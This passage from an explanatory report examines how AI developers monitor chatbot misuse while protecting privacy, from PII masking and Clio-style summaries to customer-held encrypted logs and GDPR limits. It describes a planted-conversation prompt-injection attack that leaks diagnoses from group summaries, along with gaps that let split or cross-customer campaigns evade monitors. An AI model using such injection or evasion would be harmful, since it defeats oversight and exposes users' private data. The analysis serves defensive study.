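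In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI's filter on 32 benchmarks and found recall of 70% to 85% on most collections of personal data. Recall was 49% on English financial text because the filter missed details such as employers' names. The filter found almost no names in Ukrainian and Persian text, but that test used general writing such as news, and OpenAI designed the filter to leave public information alone. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic text, recall was 89% for Russian and 86% for Arabic.

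Some of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as a personal detail. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a newer detector that caught 95% of driver's licence numbers under the researchers' own labelling rules but 60% under the benchmark's original labels.

Masking leaves most directly harmful requests readable, such as a request for ransomware. But it can hide whom an attack targets, which investigators often need to know, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Privacy Filter could mask a target's IP address, because its category for private web addresses also covers IP addresses. If a man asks in five conversations about tracking the same woman, masking her name could make the questions seem to be about five different people.

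A developer could replace her name with the same code each time, but that code would also link everything else anyone had written about her. The developer could also run its safety classifiers on the original text and mask only the stored copy. Reviewers would still have to work from the masked version, and OpenAI warns that masking too much can remove context they need.

### Identifying people from what remains

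Someone might write, "I teach the only evening class in Welsh chemistry in my town, and my son has leukaemia." None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers this sentence, but a neighbour could probably identify the writer.

AI models can now do this kind of detective work cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had conducted and published. An AI agent turned each interview into a profile, searched the web for matching people and compared the candidates. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it identified nine, misidentified two and gave no answer for 22. The researchers judged the matches by hand because they had no list of the true names. In their tests on online profiles, the agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

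Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, got around the lack of true names by generating 822 fictional interviews from public information about real people. The five best AI configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then masked the names in a sample of interviews that an AI model could already identify. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample.

That figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, because the sample contained only people whom a model had already found. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This kind of search would probably fail to identify most people from redacted text, but redaction would give much less protection to people with a public career or an unusual life.

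Writing style can identify an author too. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had AI models rewrite blog posts and reviews to hide their authors' habits while preserving the meaning. The accuracy of programs that guess who wrote a text fell by 60% to 70%. Such rewriting would suit a developer that wants to study what people ask about, but it would destroy evidence useful for abuse monitoring. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, is visible in slight differences between prompts, which the rewriting would remove.

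### Changing the code that stands for the user

A developer could instead keep the text unchanged and give each user a new pseudonym every day or month. The AOL searches were easy to trace because a single number linked all of a person's searches, so changing the pseudonym regularly should make tracing harder.

Pseudonyms help less if the text itself can show which ones belong to the same person. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) studied 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After learning from 16 prompts per user, their program matched new prompts to the right user 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Half of the prompts were shorter than 100 characters. The words people chose identified them better than the meaning of what they asked, and rewriting the prompts reduced the program's success rate to 42.9%.

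This was easier than searching a developer's whole log, because every prompt came from someone whose writing the program had already analysed. When it also had to recognise prompts from strangers, it made errors about 42% of the time. Linking gets easier with more text per person. Lermen and colleagues ran several tests, including one that split Reddit users' histories in two and matched the halves. Their best result found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of guesses correct.

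A changing pseudonym therefore works best when the developer has also deleted the text beneath it.

### Keeping scores instead of text

The earlier example of an attacker with 60 requests showed that a developer can delete the text of requests and still spot repeated suspicious ones from dated marks kept under a pseudonym. A fuller log would also record each request's category and level of concern.

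With a code that lasts for years, the scores can become a life history. Here is what one user's record might look like:

| Code | Date | Category | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | 3 March | Self-harm | Medium |
| 7f3a | 19 May | Eating disorders | Low |
| 7f3a | 2 June | Domestic violence | High |

The table doesn't quote the user, but anyone who learned whose code it was would also learn a lot about that person's difficult spring. Changing the code each month would put the three entries under different codes, but it would also split the record of an attack that ran from 20 May to 10 June across two codes.

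The developer could avoid some of these splits by keeping two lists, one with codes that change on the 1st of the month and one with codes that change on the 15th. Any campaign shorter than two weeks would then fall under a single code in at least one list. The two codes must not appear in the same entry, because a reader could then link each code to the next and follow the user indefinitely.

A running total would reveal even less. If each suspicious request added 1 to a user's total, and the total halved every 30 days, the attacker with 60 requests would average about 7.7 on the last day, compared with about 1.3 for the equally active ordinary user. The developer could tell them apart without keeping any dates or categories, but an investigator couldn't see whether the suspicious requests concerned hacking or self-harm, or whether they all came in one week.

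Another option is to score the model's replies instead of the user's words. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) did this for eight kinds of reply that might contribute to psychological harm, including claims to have emotions and help with spying on someone. The best detector had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. The researchers warn that a single detection is not evidence of harm and suggest looking for repeated ones. Used for abuse monitoring, this approach would miss an attacker whose requests the model keeps refusing, because the refusals would look harmless.

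Keeping only scores also makes it hard to appeal a mistake, such as the blocking of the pharmacist's question, and the classifier may be making the same mistake about thousands of people. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

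A jobseeker who revised her CV 20 times could therefore have built up an alarming record. If Anthropic had kept only scores, it could not have discovered the pattern or distinguished her scores from those of someone tracking a stranger. Recording the classifier's version with each score would let a developer cancel every score from a faulty version, but the developer would lose the correct ones too.

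### How Clio summarises groups

Anthropic found the mistakes about CVs with Clio, a system it built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Clio works as follows:

1. **Extract.** An AI model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, under instructions to leave out private information.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and sorts the descriptions into groups.
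3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
4. **Describe.** Another model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private information.
5. **Audit.** A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

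Clio also exposed coordinated abuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Another group of accounts used the same complicated prompt to generate sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found some of these users even though they had varied their wording enough to evade a search for identical text.

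However, Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. That version has no minimum group size or final audit, and it lets authorised staff link results to individual accounts. The privacy test on 5,000 conversations is therefore weak evidence of how well the version that caught the spammers protects privacy.

Even without those changes, Clio would be the wrong tool for detecting some of the most serious misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find an isolated extreme case, because one conversation doesn't form a group. The grant application that a classifier blocked in 2026, for work on a more transmissible virus, would probably have been lost among thousands of ordinary biology questions.

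### Attacks on group summaries

Clio's ordinary version depends on AI models following instructions to omit private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a copy of Clio they ran themselves, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. When they used Claude models, the topic descriptions still mentioned the patient's disease in 49% of cases.

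They then designed an attack for someone who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn the diagnosis. If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 fake ones about a patient who matches that description. These are too few to produce a summary unless the target's conversation is grouped with them, which brings the total to 50. The fakes also contain instructions for the describing model to include the disease in its summary.

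In tests with Claude models on a collection of 1,000 conversations, the attacker learned the disease of 39% of the targets. An AI model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed correctly for 22%, so the attack's advantage was about 17 percentage points. In a collection of 100,000, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract a disease for only 2% of targets, but every disease extracted was correct. Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's audit step out of these runs, but tested it separately and found it unreliable.

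Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that let some outside researchers use Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and reported that outside testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test did not cover cases where a researcher or an acquaintance plants conversations before the researcher reads the summaries.

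Both sides have a point. Clio can process a million conversations at a time, and an attack on a randomly chosen user would nearly always fail. But someone trying to expose a particular politician or former spouse might think a 2% chance of success is worth the effort, especially if a successful attack leaves no doubt about the answer.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the hope that a model will omit private details with a mathematical limit on what any one conversation can change. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to summaries of chatbot use. A procedure *M* is differentially private if this inequality holds for any two collections of conversations, *D* and *D′*, that differ by a single conversation:

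```
Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ
```

Here *Pr* means probability, and *S* is any set of results the procedure might produce. Including your conversation can multiply the chance of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, plus a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so your conversation makes almost no difference. The factor rises to about 2.7 if ε is 1, and to about 148 if ε is 5.

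A procedure can meet this limit by adding random noise to its counts. Suppose a developer publishes how many conversations mentioned a rare illness. With ε set to 1 and the type of noise Urania uses, the noise is 0 about 46% of the time and +1 about 17% of the time. A published count of 1 could mean that one person mentioned the illness and the noise was 0, or that nobody did and the noise was +1. The first case is only 2.7 times as likely to produce that count, so a reader who suspects that a neighbour mentioned the illness can't be sure.

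Urania follows roughly the same steps as Clio, but adds noise when it picks the group centres and when it counts the conversations in each group. It skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so an attacker can't hide instructions for it in a conversation.

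Anthropic hadn't published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that they wrote themselves. The table shows the loosest and strictest privacy settings, each with its total ε summed over the separate steps.

| Setting | Total ε | Groups found | Overlap with the simplified Clio's topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 17 | About 3,700 | 72% |
| Strictest | 5 | About 300 | 8% |

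The loosest setting gives useful summaries but almost no formal protection, because e<sup>17</sup> is about 24 million. The strictest setting loses most of the topics, and rare ones are likely to be affected most, which is a serious drawback for finding misuse. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it rated both poorly when it graded them separately, with averages below 1.4 out of 5.

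The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a user who has several. At an ε of 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7 for one conversation, but e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, for ten conversations by the same user. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history as an open problem.

Google researchers have since used Urania to study real requests for AI-generated images, as described in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). They note that in an earlier test, an attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data had little success with Urania's summaries. Actual protection can therefore be better than the formal limit suggests, at least against the attacks tried so far.

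A newer Google method produces an artificial table with roughly the same overall patterns as the real conversations. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *SHIP* that an AI model answered factual questions about WildChat 12.7 percentage points more accurately, on average, with this table than with the best earlier method. They exclude questions about individual records, which they call "inherently less compatible with privacy".

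### Why a private summary cannot name an abuser

The same inequality that protects an innocent user also protects an abuser. Suppose a system publishes a list of suspected accounts, under a privacy guarantee that covers everything each user has written. If *D* contains one abuser's conversations and *D′* is the same data without them, naming the abuser's account from *D′* would be an accusation without evidence, which the developer might tolerate one time in 1,000.

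With ε set to 1, the system could then name the real abuser with a probability of at most 0.001 × 2.7, or 0.27%, ignoring δ. With ε set to 5, the limit would be about 15%. The developer could raise ε until the system caught most abusers, but the guarantee would then give other users little protection.

A developer that wants to act on a summary therefore needs a separate way to identify the accounts behind it, with its own controls. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff review suspicious groups, and they may read the flagged conversations before the company bans anyone. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts that Clio places in such a group, since an innocent user's conversation can be placed there too.

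The link from a summary back to the accounts behind it also has to last long enough to be useful. If a summary shows 400 conversations that use the same template for fake invoices, the developer can investigate the accounts only if it still has the list of them. Once it has deleted the list, it can still train a classifier to recognise the template in future, but it can't find the people who have already used it.

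## Monitoring conversations that the developer's staff cannot read

Masking, scoring and summarising reduce what a conversation log contains. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system for business customers that instead keeps full conversations and searches them for misuse with software, without letting the developer's staff open them. In the main version of each system, the conversations are kept in the customer's own cloud storage. Both companies want to serve organisations that cannot accept the 30 days of storage that Anthropic began to require in June 2026.

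### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026 and began rolling it out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by a consultancy that summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. That summary and OpenAI's own announcement describe the following process for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR):

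1. The model answers a prompt, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply.
3. The system writes this encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
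4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for patterns.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives only a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert.
6. The customer investigates in its own systems. If it wants to appeal or explain, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content.

The customer must not set its storage to delete the records early. A company with "zero" retention can therefore have a month of conversations stored in its own account, which Convective thinks would surprise most compliance teams. If a hospital sends 10,000 requests a day and the system records 2% of them, it will hold about 6,000 encrypted exchanges at any time, some containing patients' notes. The hospital's own security and deletion rules have to cover these records.

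The hospital can also add a customer-managed key. In OpenAI's general key management service for businesses, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and gives OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with it, but the key never enters OpenAI's systems. Convective reports that when a customer uses such a key with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Someone who broke into OpenAI would find an index and OpenAI's key, but would still need the customer's key to read the records.

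In another version, which OpenAI's developer documentation calls Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI stores the records itself. OpenAI can require this version for particular models after giving a customer written notice. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, and no person reads them unless the law requires it.

That exception makes it important to know who holds the keys. In August OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content on its servers and that its staff would have no copy, but the documentation describes these logs only as encrypted. If only the customer can unlock them, OpenAI could not show them to a reviewer without the customer's help, even under a legal order. A customer on this version would need to ask whether OpenAI also holds a key.

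### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has three parts, which customers can switch on separately. They can store the monitoring data in their own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypt it with their own keys, and choose fully automated review without Anthropic's human reviewers.

Anthropic's software then analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

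Eight members of a financial security group that includes the largest US banks helped define the requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's president, Scott DePasquale, on what the members wanted to settle: who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may view the data. The table compares the two companies' answers.

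| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of traffic |
| Where | The customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | The customer's storage at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, if it opts in |
| How long | 30 days | 30 days |
| Keys | The customer can add its own | The customer can use its own |
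| Who receives alerts | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
| Review by the developer's staff | None, except for images that may show child sexual abuse | None required, if the customer opts for automated review |
| Status in December 2026 | Phased rollout since 22 September | Phased rollout to eligible customers |

Businesses have to apply for Anthropic's system, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. The rollout also depends on the cloud provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon's cloud, still lists customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage as planned. Eligible customers there have zero data retention (ZDR) until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days.

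Amazon already stores the traffic of other customers on its cloud, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. Amazon does not share the stored text with Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore truthfully promise that its employees cannot read a conversation, even when another company's employees can read it.

### Finding misuse across sessions

Anthropic's system may keep all of a business's traffic for 30 days, while OpenAI's keeps a selection. Keeping a selection is better for privacy but could miss attacks that someone has split into harmless-looking tasks.

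Suppose an attacker divides a project into 50 such tasks within 30 days, and the classifier refers none of them. Only the sampling rule can then create records, and the software needs at least two to compare. With invented sampling rates, the chances of having at least two are as follows:

| Share of exchanges sampled | Average number of the 50 tasks recorded | Chance of recording at least two |
|---|---|---|
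| 1% | 0.5 | 9% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 10% | 5 | 97% |

Two records out of 50 may still be too few to show what the project is. OpenAI could make detection more likely by having the classifier refer exchanges that are only mildly suspicious, or by tracking classifier scores over time, which doesn't require keeping the text. Most attackers also eventually slip and ask for something that stands out, but a system that has discarded the earlier, harmless-looking tasks can't review them at that point.

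Sampling could also help OpenAI estimate how many harmful exchanges its classifier misses. If a slower, more careful system checked 10,000 exchanges chosen at random from a million that the classifier had passed, and found three harmful ones, the classifier probably missed about 300 in total. Nobody would need to read the exchanges, provided that the slower system was reliable.

Separate stores make it harder for both companies to detect misuse spread across customers. If a thief spreads the 50 tasks evenly over stolen keys from five businesses, each store will hold at most ten. To detect the whole project, software would have to open five stores under five sets of keys and compare their contents. Both companies say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers.

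OpenAI could compare the safety signals instead. Five businesses that all produce "cyber, medium" signals in one week might be victims of the same thief, or they might employ security engineers. A more detailed signal, such as a code for the website under attack, would link the cases much better. But it would also reveal some of the content to OpenAI, which would weaken the privacy promise that made the system attractive.

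### When the customer is the problem

Most businesses have good reasons to act on an alert. A bank, for example, wants to know if a thief is using its API key or if its AI agent carries on after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI lists an agent that continues after being told to stop among the risks that Private Safety Processing should detect. Anthropic says that companies already watch for misconduct by their own staff and want help extending this monitoring to agents.

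Sending alerts to the customer works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The studio that passed off AI personas as real people on its dating apps was an Anthropic customer. If it had used customer-held storage and automated review, any alert about the fraud would have gone to the studio.

OpenAI has some protection against this because it also learns the category and severity, and can suspend an account without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic's announcement mentions only flags sent to the customer. But Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement that precedes the new system, and the company seems unlikely to give them up later.

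A dishonest customer could also tamper with the evidence. It controls the storage and one of the keys, so it could delete a record or withdraw OpenAI's permission to use the key. OpenAI should at least be able to tell from its index that a record is missing. Editing a record would be harder, because standard encryption methods include a check that fails if anyone has changed the file.

However, a missing record doesn't prove guilt. A new administrator at an honest hospital might set all its storage to delete files after seven days, and the gap would look like a deliberate one. The developer could prevent further misuse by suspending a customer that failed to explain or repair the gap, but it couldn't find out what the model had already helped the customer do.

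Both companies also choose which customers may use these systems. Checks on a customer's identity and business would keep out many shell companies, but they would not catch a corrupt department in a respectable firm. They also would not help if the employee who receives the alerts is the one misusing the model, so a customer should send alerts to more than one person.

### Judging an alert without the text

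Suppose OpenAI receives the signal "cyber, high" about a company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses. The company may be doing what its clients pay for, or one of its employees may be attacking a stranger. OpenAI cannot tell which from those two words, and because serious misuse is rare, most such signals will probably be false alarms.

OpenAI says the customer can investigate and share what it finds. This is reasonable for many businesses. The testing company can look up the target and the signed contract and send OpenAI both. But a law firm whose prompts contain a client's privileged documents may have to disclose them to keep its access to the model. If OpenAI acts on severity alone, the firm could lose access because of a mistake it is not free to correct.

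Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound Research described this division of labour in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate the case itself. A week later, Anthropic announced a system that also leaves the case with the customer.

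Anthropic still says that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but under the new system the reviewer can work for the customer. This may improve some decisions. For example, a bank's reviewer can find out whether a colleague had permission to run a security test, which an Anthropic employee could not easily do.

A bank's reviewer sees only that bank's alerts. Someone at Anthropic who had seen the same unusual prompt at ten other companies might recognise it as part of a campaign, even though it looks like a harmless oddity to each company. Anthropic could describe known campaigns to its customers, as security companies publish warnings about new attacks, but only after someone has recognised them.

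### Confidential computing and attestation

Some software has to decrypt and read the records, wherever they are stored. A customer-managed key doesn't determine who can see the text while it is decrypted. If OpenAI's software has permission to decrypt a record, an engineer who can change that software might make it copy the text elsewhere. The customer would see only that the software had used the key, as it does every day.

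Confidential computing processes data in isolated hardware, as Signal's enclave does with address books, and is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading it. Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA now sell hardware that can run whole AI models this way.

The user also needs evidence of what is running inside. Attestation provides it in the form of a certificate, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software. As Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes it, an open version works roughly like this:

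1. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. A fingerprint is a hash, so changing the program changes it.
2. The hardware signs a certificate that states which program it is running.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the certificate with the published fingerprint.
4. If they match, the customer's software sends the prompt in encrypted form, and only the program inside the isolated hardware can decrypt it.
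5. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can later check what was running on a particular day.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the published code copies every prompt into a file, the hardware will still sign a valid certificate for that code. Somebody competent has to read the code and reread it after each update, which would mean 52 reviews a year for a provider that updates its software weekly.

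Abuse monitoring makes public review harder. If a developer publishes its detection software in full, attackers can run it and reword their prompts until nothing triggers an alert. If it publishes only a fingerprint of the software, customers can confirm that the program hasn't changed but not what it does. The developer could let an independent auditor read the code in confidence, then publish the fingerprint of the approved version. Around September 2026, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria by which its software judges a conversation unsafe.

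Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, acknowledges that parts of this remain unsolved. In the abstract of a talk in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. The challenges Tetali lists include appeals, incidents, software updates and the question of which parts of a system people must trust.

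### How isolated systems have failed

Several smaller companies already sell AI services on isolated hardware, but their record in November 2026 was poor. Miller, who reviews such systems, describes three cases in which the weakness was around the hardware or in the software running on it.

The first came to light when the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala, which runs only on isolated hardware. Attackers had breached a Phala server through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. The server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the isolation was not in use.

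At another provider, NEAR AI, the isolation was working. But the program that ran NEAR AI's models inside it had an administrative function that could run incoming data as code, and NEAR AI had never set a password for that function. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second mistake, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach an administrative route from outside and run malicious code inside the isolation, where the hardware shielded it from everyone else.

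The provider Venice advertised end-to-end encryption for conversations with models on isolated hardware. A researcher who goes by KTibow found that the key for encrypting each answer passed through Venice's server without end-to-end encryption. An insider at Venice or a hacker who broke in could have replaced it with their own key and read the answers.

Outside reviewers had looked at much of this code. The company teemoon had warned in August that NEAR AI's controls could be used without a password, but it missed the two flaws that made the attack possible. Four volunteer reviews of Venice since March, including Miller's own, had missed the problem with the key. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services.

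OpenAI and Anthropic have far larger security teams than the small companies that failed, so we can infer little from those failures about how often security at OpenAI or Anthropic would fail. But the failures do show that "the hardware was isolated" can be true even during a breach. Moore's method is useful because any customer can copy it. A bank could put a fake password in a prompt and watch for anyone trying to use it, although this wouldn't detect someone who read the prompt and did nothing.

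### Private Inference and services for consumers

On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), the service keeps prompts and replies inside isolated hardware while the model processes them, and uses attestation to let customers check the arrangement. A report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), describes it as an alpha version with no published price.

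Private Safety Processing limits access to stored records, while Private Inference limits access while the model is reading and writing. OpenAI sells the two together as Private Intelligence. Private Inference alone doesn't help detect misuse across sessions, because it doesn't provide a record of earlier conversations. A classifier inside the isolated hardware could check each exchange, encrypt suspicious ones, and pass them to Private Safety Processing.

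Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a consumer service that handles AI tasks too demanding for the user's own device. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards. Software can still refuse a dangerous request as it arrives, but if someone spreads an attack over 50 requests, no one can compare them later because the text isn't stored. Apple can accept this limitation more easily than the developer of a frontier model can, because a service that mostly rewrites emails and summarises messages is of little use to a hacker.

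A consumer service could count each account's blocked requests without keeping the conversations. The isolated program might update the count and encrypt it so that no other program could read it. If the count reached 50 in a month, the program would alert staff. Staff would learn nothing about accounts below that number, but they would have to judge each flagged account without reading its conversations.

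For now, the new controls from OpenAI and Anthropic are only for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's storage rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

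These designs would have to change to work for consumers. Hardly anyone has a cloud storage account set up for encrypted logs, and an individual has no security department to review alerts. If a man asked how to read his former partner's messages, the alert would go to the man himself. The developer would have to hold the records and receive the alerts, so the main protection against its own staff would be isolated hardware and outside audits.

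OpenAI has expressed interest in something similar. The 2025 essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* quotes OpenAI's hope that new features will keep private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". The essay takes this to mean isolated hardware like the hardware Apple uses and Meta has used for AI features in WhatsApp.

### How close this comes to a messenger

These systems give business customers one of Signal's protections, since the operator's staff cannot casually read what people write. Private Cloud Compute is the closest to Signal because its operator also promises to keep no content, and it is the least able to detect a slow attack. Gogia explains that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

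Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep records that include the text of conversations. A thief who gained access to a bank's cloud account and its keys could read up to a month of recorded conversations, whereas Signal has no store of messages to steal. Each bank, hospital and law firm now has to guard its own collection, though it may do this well.

Employees may also see the change differently from their employers. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's AI model about her own drinking, and the classifier refers the exchange for review. Under Anthropic's June rule, a reviewer who had never met her might have read it. If the hospital stores the conversations and receives the alerts, the reader could be someone in its security department who knows her name and may have to decide whether to tell her manager.

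## What the law says must be deleted and what must be kept

Neither EU nor US law sets a general deadline for companies to delete chatbot conversations. In the EU, a company must justify how long it stores them. US federal law also has no general rule on how long companies must keep them, though some narrower laws affect these conversations.

### The European duties to limit data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about a person who can be identified. It applies to a US developer that offers its chatbot to people in the EU. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains that a company may collect data only for a specific purpose that it tells people about (purpose limitation), and only the data it needs for that purpose (data minimisation). The company may also keep the data only for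 a limited time (storage limitation), which the GDPR says should be "a strict minimum".

The GDPR's introduction adds that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. The company must also be able to show that it complies, and must tell people how long it will keep their data or how it will set that period.

Purpose limitation matters once a log exists, because other teams may find uses for it. Suppose a developer stores conversations to detect hacking and later wants to train a model on them. Unless users consent or a law allows it, the developer must consider how closely the two purposes are related, what users would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect users and what safeguards exist. Training a commercial chatbot on a security log would probably be hard to defend, since users would not expect it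 and the log might contain their medical questions.

These duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If a hospital keeps its AI conversations in its own cloud storage for 30 days, it can't rely entirely on the developer to justify that period, even if the developer chose it.

### Testing a 30-day conversation log

Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. Consent would work badly for abuse monitoring because people can withdraw it at any time, and an attacker would do so. A developer can instead rely on legitimate interests. This basis allows processing that is necessary for the developer's or someone else's interests, unless the rights and interests of the people whose data is used outweigh those interests.

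The GDPR recognises processing data to prevent fraud or protect networks as a legitimate interest, but only as far as strictly necessary. Looking for a thief who is using a bank's API key fits this well. If a man asks a chatbot how to read his former partner's messages, the developer can cite the partner's interests, even though the man is not attacking the developer's network.

The developer must then show that it needs the log. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on legitimate interests in 2024. According to Privacy World (2024), companies should specify what type of fraud they want to prevent and what data they need to prevent it. By that standard, keeping conversations "for safety" would be too vague a purpose.

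A better justification would say what kind of misuse each record helps detect. For example, the developer could keep text to detect campaigns split into harmless-looking tasks, dated marks to detect repeated suspicious requests, and connection records to detect floods of requests. It would then have to explain why it keeps everyone's text when it could keep less for some of these purposes.

The answer can also change as technology improves. If OpenAI's customer-held records prove as useful for detecting misuse as a log on the developer's own servers, that log becomes harder to justify.

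Finally, the developer must weigh its interest in keeping the log against users' privacy. The law firm A&O Shearman notes the EDPB's warning that some security tools analyse the content of communications intrusively and on a large scale, which significantly affects this balance. Strict access controls and automatic deletion would help the developer's case, but storage would still matter because the GDPR counts storing data as processing even if nobody reads it.

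A 30-day log could pass this test if the developer restricted access, used the log only for stated kinds of misuse and could show that a shorter period would miss such misuse. Anthropic keeps flagged text for two years, which is harder to justify for the many conversations that a classifier flagged wrongly, especially once a reviewer has cleared them.

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and a substantial public interest that has a basis in law, but none of them fits well when a developer logs millions of people's conversations because a few might be dangerous. Developers therefore have a good legal reason to delete such data early or avoid storing it.

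### Breyer: security is a reason to keep logs

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered security logs in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer sued to stop German federal websites from storing his IP address after his visits. Most of the sites logged the page requested, the time, the amount of data transferred, whether the request succeeded and the visitor's IP address, much as an ordinary access log does. They also logged whatever visitors typed into search fields. The government wanted the records to prevent attacks and prosecute the attackers.

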